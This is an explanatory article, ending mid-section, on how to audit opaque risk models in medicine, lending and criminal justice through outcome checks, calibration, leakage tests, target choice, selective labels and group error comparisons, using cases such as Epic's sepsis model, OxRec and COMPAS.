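# Auditing opaque predictive models in medicine, finance and justice without relying on explanations

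## What an opaque predictive model is and what an audit has to show

A predictive model turns recorded facts about a person into an estimate of something nobody knows yet, such as whether a hospital patient will deteriorate by tomorrow or whether a borrower will stop paying. The estimate is usually a risk score, a number for how likely the outcome is. A model is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to prediction, because the computation is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both. Hospitals, lenders and courts use such models. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales apply a system that predicts reoffending to more than 1,300 people a day, according to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*.

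In an audit, the auditor systematically checks a model against criteria they set beforehand, and must be able to report failure. What the audit has to check depends on how the model was built and how its output leads to a decision.

### From past records to a decision

Developers start with records of people whose outcomes they already know. Each record pairs inputs, such as age, blood pressure or missed payments, with a label, which is the outcome that followed. A learning algorithm then searches for a function that predicts the labels from the inputs. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes this process in neural networks, where the algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step to bring the predictions closer to the known labels. The developers then test the model on records they held back from training.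 If it does well, they put it to use. Otherwise, they change the settings and train again. The quantity in the label is the model's target, and it may differ from what the model's users care about.

In medicine, eCARTv5 scores patients on ordinary hospital wards for their risk of being transferred to intensive care or dying on the ward within 24 hours. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained it on 901,491 admissions, using 97 inputs that include breathing rate, laboratory values, nurses' entries and the time of day. Each new entry in a patient's record produces a new score between 0 and 100.

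To turn a score into a decision, the hospital needs a threshold, the value at which a score sets off an alert. With the threshold at 93, eCARTv5 caught 51.8% of the observations that preceded a deterioration, and 9.0% of its alerts were right. With the model unchanged and the threshold at 97, it caught only 38.6%, but 14.2% of its alerts were right. Which threshold is better depends on how many missed patients a hospital will accept to spare its staff false alarms, which statistics can't determine.

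Credit scoring works similarly, except that one company builds the score and another sets the threshold. VantageScore, a joint venture of the three large US credit bureaus, says in its *Lender FAQs* that it built its 4.0 model from 45 million anonymised credit files covering 2014 to 2016. The target, which the industry calls a "performance definition", is falling 90 days or more behind on any obligation within 24 months, according to VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* Lenders and the buyers of their loans decide what score is good enough. Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys home loans from US lenders, long required a credit score of at least 620 for loans that went through its automated underwriting system. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) replaced that minimum with a risk standard inside the system for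 new cases from 16 November 2025. The system still has a cut-off, but borrowers can no longer check their score against a published minimum.

The justice example is OxRec, which the Dutch probation services adopted in 2018. Researchers at the University of Oxford trained it on data from 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch version uses thirteen inputs, including age, income, drug use and a neighbourhood score, to estimate the chance of reoffending within one or two years. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), lists the thresholds for each risk category. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and anything above as high. For violent reoffending the limits are 10% and 30%, so a 20% chance counts as medium rather than low.

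### Complexity and secrecy

eCARTv5 would be hard to follow even if everything about it were disclosed. It uses gradient-boosted trees, an algorithm that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Anyone with the code could calculate the score, but a clinician could not keep the whole calculation in mind and see why a patient scored 95 rather than 80. Stein and Raidl similarly argue that even the designers of a neural network, with full access to its training, may not understand how it learned what it did, so limited access cannot be the whole cause of opacity.

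US courts use COMPAS to score defendants from 1 to 10. According to documentation from its developer, Northpointe, the score is a weighted sum. Answers to a questionnaire, 137 variables in all, are combined into a handful of subscales, and the program multiplies each subscale and two age variables by a weight and adds the results. Most of this is ordinary arithmetic, but Northpointe does not publish the weights. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis, whom COMPAS had rated a high risk, argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a sentencing judge's use of a secret formula violated due process. The court ruled unanimously that judges may consider the score if they observe certain cautions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's summary, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), although the algorithm remained a trade secret.

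Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, criticize COMPAS for being both complicated and secret. Complication hides clerical errors, because a mistyped answer is hard to notice among so many. Secrecy stops outsiders from recalculating an individual score or checking what the developer has written about the method. The researchers attempted such a check with data from Broward County, Florida. A person with no criminal history before the current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula uses age as the documentation describes, those lowest scores should fall along a straight line when plotted against age. Instead they fell along a line that bends at about 33 and again at about 50, which suggests that the documentation misdescribes how the formula uses age. This inference depends on assumptions about subscales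 that the researchers could not compute, and because the model is secret, only the developer could confirm it.

The software that ran OxRec contained errors even though the tool's formula was public and simple enough for a spreadsheet. The inspectorate found that the probation services' software had swapped the formula for prisoners with the formula for everyone else, and had used 0.512 where the published weight for drug misuse is 0.571. Both errors dated from 2018, and the services had been running the tool some 43,500 times a year. To measure the effect, the inspectorate ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs through the intended calculation and through the actual one, which also left out two of the original inputs. The risk category differed in about 21% of combinations for general reoffending and about 6% for violent reoffending. Each combination counted once, however rare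 it may be among real defendants, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how many people received the wrong category. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the services had paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. Outsiders had the formula but not the software, which ran inside the services' own system, and the errors went unnoticed until the inspectorate examined the source code.

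### Counting right and wrong predictions

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. The model flags 200 patients. In total, 100 patients deteriorate, including 70 of those flagged.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, here 70 of 200, or 35%. The false positive rate is the share of patients who stay well whom the model flags, here 130 of 900, or about 14%. People often confuse the last two figures. In this example, nearly two flags in three are wrong even though the false positive rate is only about 14%, because patients who stay well outnumber those who deteriorate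 nine to one.

The gap widens as the outcome gets rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients deteriorated, a model with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would produce 14 correct flags and about 142 wrong ones, so 9% of its flags would be correct. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. The model in the table classifies about 840 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a model that never flagged anybody would classify about 900 correctly.

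Each figure also depends on a rule for what counts as a hit or a miss. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a ward model that issues amber and red alerts. Under its scoring rule, the absence of an alert 12 to 24 hours before the event does not count as a miss. A stricter rule would have given the same model a lower sensitivity. This is one reason for auditors to fix their criteria before they see the results.

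All these numbers are for a single threshold. The AUC, or C statistic, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random person who has the outcome scores higher than a random person who does not. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks everybody correctly has an AUC of 1. Churpek and colleagues compared individual scores instead of people, and report an AUC of 0.834 for eCARTv5 on past records from 21 hospitals. On the same records, its predecessor eCARTv2, which a spreadsheet can compute, reached 0.775, and MEWS, which nurses can work out by hand, reached 0.704. The higher AUC is the practical reason to accept a model nobody can follow, although some of the gain may come from the additional inputs. This reason may not hold in other fields. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models using age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately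 as complex ones.

A high AUC shows that a model ranks people well, but not that its predicted percentages are accurate. The percentages are well calibrated if they match observed rates: among people scored at 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome. When OxRec's developers tested it on Dutch data before its introduction, it greatly overestimated reoffending, so they multiplied everyone's prediction by a constant factor to bring the average down. This kind of correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC stays the same.

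Many models add up the effects of their inputs as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any sum of effects converts to a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds always doubles the odds, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. A probability of 10% rises to 18%, while one of 50% rises to 67%.

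### What an audit has to establish

None of these measures can show whether a model predicts the wrong thing. In England and Wales, reoffending means reconviction within two years of release, as The Conversation's *A black box AI system has been influencing criminal justice decisions* notes. A model with this target misses crimes that never lead to a conviction, and if the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, the model will learn that difference too. An auditor therefore has to check that the target is the right one before testing how well the model predicts it.

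A model's accuracy has to hold for the people it now scores. A difference between the people or conditions a model was trained on and those it is used on is called distribution shift. The shift was large for OxRec, which was trained on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009 and then tested on Dutch probation clients, many of whom had never been in prison and some of whom had not been convicted by a court. The definitions of the inputs also changed. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they were paid for at least four hours a month, whereas the Dutch services also counted volunteering and caring for children. The AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.68. The researchers who ran the Dutch test thought that the new definitions and the differences between the two populations may both have contributed.

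An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups. A false positive rate of 14% overall can mean 10% in one group and 25% in another, and an auditor can find this out only by calculating the rate for each group separately. The inspectorate warned that OxRec's use of neighbourhood and income data could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. The probation services had never measured discrimination because they had judged that there was none.

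Models also receive inputs that developers did not plan for or that rarely appear in test data, such as mistyped values, missing test results, and patients unlike anyone in the records. OxRec's Dutch software treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so it scored people with a psychotic disorder too low. An auditor can look for such faults with a behavioural test, which means feeding the model chosen inputs and judging the outputs.

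Finally, an audit has to show whether using the model improves outcomes. At its higher threshold, eCARTv5 raised the alarm a median of five hours before the deterioration, but this helps a patient only if staff respond by doing something they would not have done anyway. The inspectorate detailed OxRec's errors but did not examine how far the scores had influenced probation officers' advice or how courts had weighed that advice.

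### Explanations, evidence and auditors

People rejected by a lender may want to know why, and in some settings the law entitles them to an answer. That answer explains one decision, whereas evidence that a model is safe concerns its behaviour over many people. VantageScore provides the two separately. It publishes a list of reason codes, which help consumers understand how to raise their scores, and it tests whether people with similar scores default at similar rates in different groups. The company reports that it has found no statistical bias. Accurate reason codes would not show that the scores were well calibrated, and an applicant can receive a well-calibrated score without learning what to change.

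Who tests a model matters because insiders know the system best but also have the most to lose from a bad result. VantageScore tests its own product, and the team that built eCARTv5 also ran its trials. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) distinguish internal auditors from external ones, whom the organisation hires under contract, and from third parties, whom it does not hire. New York City requires automated hiring tools to have a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. The Dutch inspectorate is a third party with legal powers. Journalists and academic researchers are also third parties, but they often work without the company's cooperation and have to use whatever data they can get, as the news organisation ProPublica and later Rudin and colleagues did with COMPAS.

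Researchers disagree about whether auditors must understand a model to judge it. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and they consider querying the minimum for a meaningful audit, though not always enough. Rudin and colleagues argue that errors will go unnoticed in a model outsiders cannot read, and that courts should use transparent models instead.

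## Checking predictions against what happened

An auditor can test a model without reading its code by comparing its predictions with what later happened to the people it scored. Medical researchers call this validation, and bank supervisors call it outcomes analysis. In an external validation, researchers use cases from outside the organisations that supplied the training data. In a local validation, a hospital or lender uses its own recent cases to check whether the model works there. Either way, the auditor needs only each person's score and outcome, so the method suits secret models as well as complicated ones.

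### The steps of an outcome check

Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based group of nine hospitals, ran such a check before considering whether to use a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model comes from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

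The auditor first defines which patients to include, because this choice has a large effect on the results. This study covered adults who came to the emergency department or entered hospital directly, and excluded stays of less than an hour. About 68% of these patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them below the sick ones. The AUC was 0.89 across all stays, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart.

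The auditor also decides beforehand how much error is acceptable. Dutta and colleagues specified in advance which thresholds they would report, including one that caught at least 80% of sepsis cases and one at which at least 15% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The auditor next chooses test cases, which should be more recent than the training data and come from where the model is used. The hospitals had trained the model on about 250,000 of their own patient stays from the first five months of 2023, and they tested it on 198,494 stays between March and August 2024. The researchers also read 35 randomly chosen patient records to check that their database queries identified sepsis correctly.

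Nobody changed the model's version, settings or calibration during the test. If Epic had updated it halfway through, the results would have described neither version. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, but staff never saw the scores, so they could not act on a warning and prevent the outcome it predicted.

The auditor uses the scores and outcomes to compute the AUC, the calibration and the errors at the working threshold. At a threshold of 9, which the researchers chose as the best balance between missed cases and false alarms, the model flagged 82.4% of the stays with sepsis and 19.3% of those without. Of the flagged stays, 11.4% involved sepsis, so staff would have to assess about nine patients to find one case. At this threshold, the model would have met a hospital's requirement to catch 80% of cases with no more than ten assessments per case found, but not a requirement that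 a fifth of the alerts be right.

The model did worse on calibration than on AUC. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them with observed rates. The average gap was about 5 percentage points, which is large when only 2.9% of stays involved sepsis. A clinician who read the rescaled score as a probability could be badly misled.

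Each figure needs a confidence interval, which shows how much the figure might change if the hospital repeated the check on another sample of similar patients. Dutta and colleagues used bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from their own data and recalculating the results each time. They drew whole stays instead of single scores, because successive scores for one patient are nearly the same and counting them as separate evidence would make the interval too narrow. Their interval for the AUC ran from 0.89 to 0.90. It reflects only chance variation in the sample, and does not allow for a different hospital or a change in how doctors record sepsis.

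### Ruling out rare failures

Some failures are so harmful that a hospital or lender wants to know they almost never happen. A test that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on how often they occur. Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1−p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because at any higher rate the test would probably have found at least one failure. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

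After 300 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, so the auditor needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim. If the claim is about a group that makes up 2% of patients, the auditor needs to collect about 150,000 patients to get 3,000 from that group.

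These numbers count only people in whom the failure could occur, which for missed sepsis means people who have it. At Mass General Brigham, showing that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases would take 3,000 sepsis cases without a miss, or roughly 100,000 stays. Showing the same for a group that makes up 2% of patients would take about 5 million stays. At the study's pace that is more than eleven years, by which time the hospitals would surely have replaced the model. The study's smallest racial category contained 36 sepsis cases. Even if the model had caught all 36, a true miss rate of 8% would have been consistent with the data.

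Waiting longer will not always solve this, since the rule holds only if future cases resemble those in the test. An auditor who needs assurance about very rare failures can try to provoke them with behavioural tests.

### Epic's sepsis model in other hospitals

Outside researchers had already tested an earlier version of Epic's model, and their results made it the best-known example of a failed external validation. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model was proprietary, and no independent researcher had checked its performance at the University of Michigan's health system before a team there did, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

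The team collected the scores from 38,455 hospitalisations of nearly 28,000 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the hospital's working threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). A flagged patient had a 12% chance of having or developing sepsis.

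Missed cases are less serious if doctors spot them anyway, and 60% of the patients the model missed did receive timely antibiotics. That leaves nearly 700 whom neither the model nor the staff caught in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics promptly. These are the patients an alert could have helped, and they make up 7% of all sepsis cases.

Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The company also pointed to a study at another health system that associated the model with lower mortality, which is evidence about its use rather than its accuracy. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap in AUC to the definition of sepsis. He explains in the University of Michigan's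 *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had timed their onset by when clinicians intervened. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had measured different things.

Epic's first sepsis model also fell short of the company's figures outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three validations of the model, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUC of 0.65. Individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the best result was below Epic's lowest figure. Epic's general deterioration index had a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 implied by Epic's own figures, but its end-of-life index fell from 0.89 to 0.76. Nobody could have told from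 Epic's documents which figures external validation would support.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the old formula with gradient-boosted trees, which eCARTv5 also uses, and let hospitals tune the model on their own data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model was more opaque but performed better at every site, which only outcome data could establish.

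The results still differed a good deal between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. When each site used the threshold that caught 60% of its cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally.

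Even a local validation can overstate the accuracy of a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes. Researchers usually reduce each hospital stay to a single score. For a patient who develops sepsis, they might take the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for anyone else the highest score of the whole stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, point out that this method relies on knowing when sepsis began, which staff do not know when an alert appears. They ran the revised model silently on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. Using one score per stay, they obtained an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts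 per true one.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell again, to 0.53, apparently because an early false alarm silenced later alerts that would have been right. The Tufts figures are probably worse than most hospitals would see, because Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients and the researchers averaged AUCs calculated separately for each hour of a stay. Using a locally trained version, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for predictions eight hours ahead. The difference between analysing stays and analysing alerts still matters, because nurses and doctors have to respond to alerts.

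### Information from after the fact

A prediction is useful only if it is based on information people had when they needed the prediction. Leakage occurs when the inputs contain information that comes from the outcome or from someone's response to it.

The first Epic model used antibiotic orders among its inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a rising score could reflect their suspicion. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on such clues, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded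 scores from after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids or a blood culture.

Some of that fall could be because records contain less data early in a stay. But in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had acted before the patient met the formal criteria, so most of the model's correct warnings were about patients whom clinicians were already treating or investigating. The revised model does better on the same test. Dutta and colleagues used the definition of sepsis on which they had trained the model, and saw no drop in AUC when they discarded scores from after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they discarded scores from after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

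A cruder kind of leakage arises when researchers train and test on old records. Hospitals finalise diagnosis codes for billing after discharge, but databases list them alongside the patient's first blood pressure reading as if both had been available on admission. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used these codes alone to predict death in hospital across 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. Their models reached AUCs of about 0.97, and the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. The researchers then reviewed 92 published models that used the same family of databases to predict events within a single admission, and found that 37 relied on such codes despite warnings against this in the documentation.

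To prevent this, an auditor fixes the moment of prediction and checks whether the system had stored each input by then. Dates in the record can mislead. For instance, hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission" but add the mark after coding. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time the data entered the system. Running a model silently on live patients rules out this error, because a code that does not exist yet cannot affect a score. But it does not remove the problem that Kamran and colleagues found, because an antibiotic order is already available at the moment of prediction. An auditor can detect that problem only by separating scores produced before the doctor acted from those produced afterward.

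### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

The best-known model with the wrong target is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex medical needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of uncontrolled illness in the records of Black and White patients to whom the algorithm had given the same risk score. The Black patients were considerably sicker.

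The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Even an accurate prediction would underestimate Black patients' needs, because they had less access to care and the health system therefore spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Cost can still seem a reasonable stand-in for illness, since sick people need more care and health systems already hold the figures. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, the measured bias fell by 84% when they changed the target so that it no longer relied on future cost alone.

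Comparing predicted cost with actual cost could not have exposed this. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a second outcome that was closer to the programme's purpose. Auditors can do the same wherever the records contain such a measure. Otherwise, somebody has to defend the choice of target by argument. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, propose that every audit name the person or body who chose the target, list the alternatives they considered, and explain why the recorded quantity represents the real goal.

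Sepsis models face a milder version of the same difficulty, because no single test establishes when sepsis begins. Dutta and colleagues scored the same stays against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, and the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. It is possible that none of the definitions matches what doctors need. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start seven hours before the onset given by Sepsis-3, the definition Epic used for its revised model. At Emory, the revised model's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before that onset. If the clinicians' answers are typical, many of those alerts came too late to be of much use, even though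 they were correct by the definition.

Criminal justice records contain arrests and convictions, but judges want to know about offences. Suppose that 20% of the people released into each of two neighbourhoods go on to commit an offence, and that the police arrest half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 10% and 5%. A model that predicts these rates is perfectly calibrated against the records, but it rates people in the first neighbourhood as twice as likely to reoffend as people in the second, although the true rates are equal.

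Giving a model more data can make its scores less accurate when the training labels are biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should include all the information they have, because the model will ignore anything useless. In the example, the neighbourhood carries no information about offending but improves the prediction of arrests. The algorithm will therefore use it, and its scores will be further from the truth about offending than if the developers had left it out. An auditor who has only arrest records cannot see this error, because the same records supply both the training labels and the test answers.

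### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes the outcome is known for only some of the people the model scores. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether defendants reoffend while awaiting trial only if it releases them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for evaluating a new system come from decisions made under the old one.

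In a hypothetical example, 1,000 loan applicants have the same values for every input a model uses. Loan officers also meet the applicants and approve the 400 who make the best impression. The table shows what would happen if the lender gave everyone a loan.

| | Approved | Rejected | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| Default rate | 5% | 25% | 17% |

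The lender's records contain only the first column. A model trained on them predicts a 5% risk for every applicant with such a file, and checking the outcomes of past loans confirms that 5% is exactly right. If the lender then dismisses its loan officers and approves everyone the model rates at 5% risk, 17% of them will default.

The lender's own data would not reveal the mistake, because they are consistent with an overall default rate of 2%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, and with one of 62%, if all of them would have. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, such data cannot determine a model's average error over the whole population. Retraining can make the problem worse once the model decides who gets a loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026)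 gives an example in which a model that learns only from the people it accepted ends up arbitrarily far from the correct one.

Doctors decide whom to test, and the resulting error can reverse a model's ranking of patients. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models used to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The models read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of the disease often do not show up on an ECG, and doctors can confirm the diagnosis only with an invasive test.

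In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 50 have a form of the disease that an ECG cannot show. Doctors notice other warning signs, such as chest pain, and test 45 of these 50, along with 95 of the 950 healthy patients. The hidden form is present in 45 of the 140 tested patients (32%) and 5 of the 860 untested ones (0.6%). If doctors test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG, whatever their other symptoms, the hidden form will be no more common among these patients than in the population, at 5%. A model trained on tested patients will therefore learn that a normal ECG is a sign of the hidden form, which is false for patients in general.

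Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had undergone the invasive test, to predict whether doctors would go on to restore blood flow with a stent or bypass surgery. Among tested patients, the AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.77. That outcome does not exist for untested patients, so the researchers used major cardiac events in the next 30 days instead, and the AUCs fell to between 0.38 and 0.48. An AUC below 0.5 means the patients who had an event tended to have lower scores than those who did not.

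The change of outcome could account for some of this drop but is unlikely to account for all of it, because other models did well on the same untested patients and substitute outcome. Those trained on forms of the disease visible on an ECG scored between 0.68 and 0.71, whereas one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31.

There are several remedies for selective labels, but each has drawbacks. The simplest is to give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. This works only if the data include everything that influenced the decision, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that it is impossible to adjust for unrecorded factors, such as the impression an applicant made at an interview. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of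 expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar released defendants to give extra weight to.

Lenders often use reject inference, estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved and adding the estimates to the data. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) tested this method against data from a randomised trial that represented the whole population of borrowers. Reject inference improved the models only modestly, and correcting how the models were evaluated helped more. The researchers estimated that allowing for uncertainty about rejected applicants when deciding what share of applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%.

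Another approach uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a lender assigns applicants to its officers at random, 1,000 to each. A strict officer approves 400, of whom 20 default, and a lenient officer approves 800, of whom 100 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have approved, the additional 400 applicants, whom the strict officer would have rejected, account for 80 defaults, a rate of 20%. The lender still doesn't know how the 200 applicants whom both officers would reject would have performed, and the calculation fails if the officers disagree about who is risky as well as about how much risk to take.

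Experts can fill part of the remaining gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the cases on which experts consistently agree as a substitute for missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies a related idea to predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It scores the model against known outcomes where they exist and, for the other patients, against experts' estimates of what would have happened. Comparing a model with experts measures whether it agrees with them, so if the experts share a mistaken belief, a model that reproduces it will score well.

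The most reliable remedy for the missing outcomes is for the lender to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and observe whether they repay. The lender can treat the resulting losses as a cost of the audit. Courts can hardly release defendants at random, so auditors of bail models must rely on differences in how often judges release defendants, and on assumptions about defendants no judge would release.

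## Comparing errors between groups of people

A group audit can find differences that an overall error rate hides. The auditor repeats the outcome check separately for each group and compares the results. The only information needed beyond that for an ordinary outcome check is which group each person belongs to. Before the audit, the auditor chooses the groups, the threshold, the measure to compare and the largest gap they will accept.

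How an auditor defines the groups can determine whether a model passes. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes fairness audits of models that judge US mortgage applications. The official records sort applications into male, female and joint, where joint means that the applicant and co-applicant differ in sex. When the same models ran at different levels of numerical precision, some verdicts flipped between pass and fail. With the official groups, every flip on the mortgage data involved a joint category, which describes an application rather than a person. Excluding the joint categories reduced the flips but did not eliminate them.

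### Measures of equality

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, whether or not the flags are right. US employment regulators use a version of it for hiring. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds demographic parity hard to justify for predictions of crime.

A model has equal false positive rates across groups if, among people who do not go on to have the outcome, it flags the same share of each group. Auditors usually also compare false negative rates, the shares of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag.

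Calibration within groups requires people with the same score to have the outcome at the same rate whatever their group, for example whether they are men or women. Predictive parity is a simpler version that requires only the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, to be equal across groups. A calibrated model can fail predictive parity, for instance if the flagged members of one group mostly score just above the threshold and those of another group score much higher.

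Comparing AUCs cannot replace these measures. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports an AUC of 0.81 both for patients aged 65 or over and for younger patients, although hospitals admitted 56% of the older patients and 31% of the younger ones. The model ranks patients about equally well within each age group, but its error rates at a shared threshold could still differ between the groups.

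### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known group audit is ProPublica's 2016 study, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. The team kept only the pretrial scores and matched names and birth dates to court and jail records to see whom the police arrested again within two years. In a sample of 400, about 4% of the matches were wrong. The team treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending.

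| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black people as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had failed to flag white people far more often than Black people.

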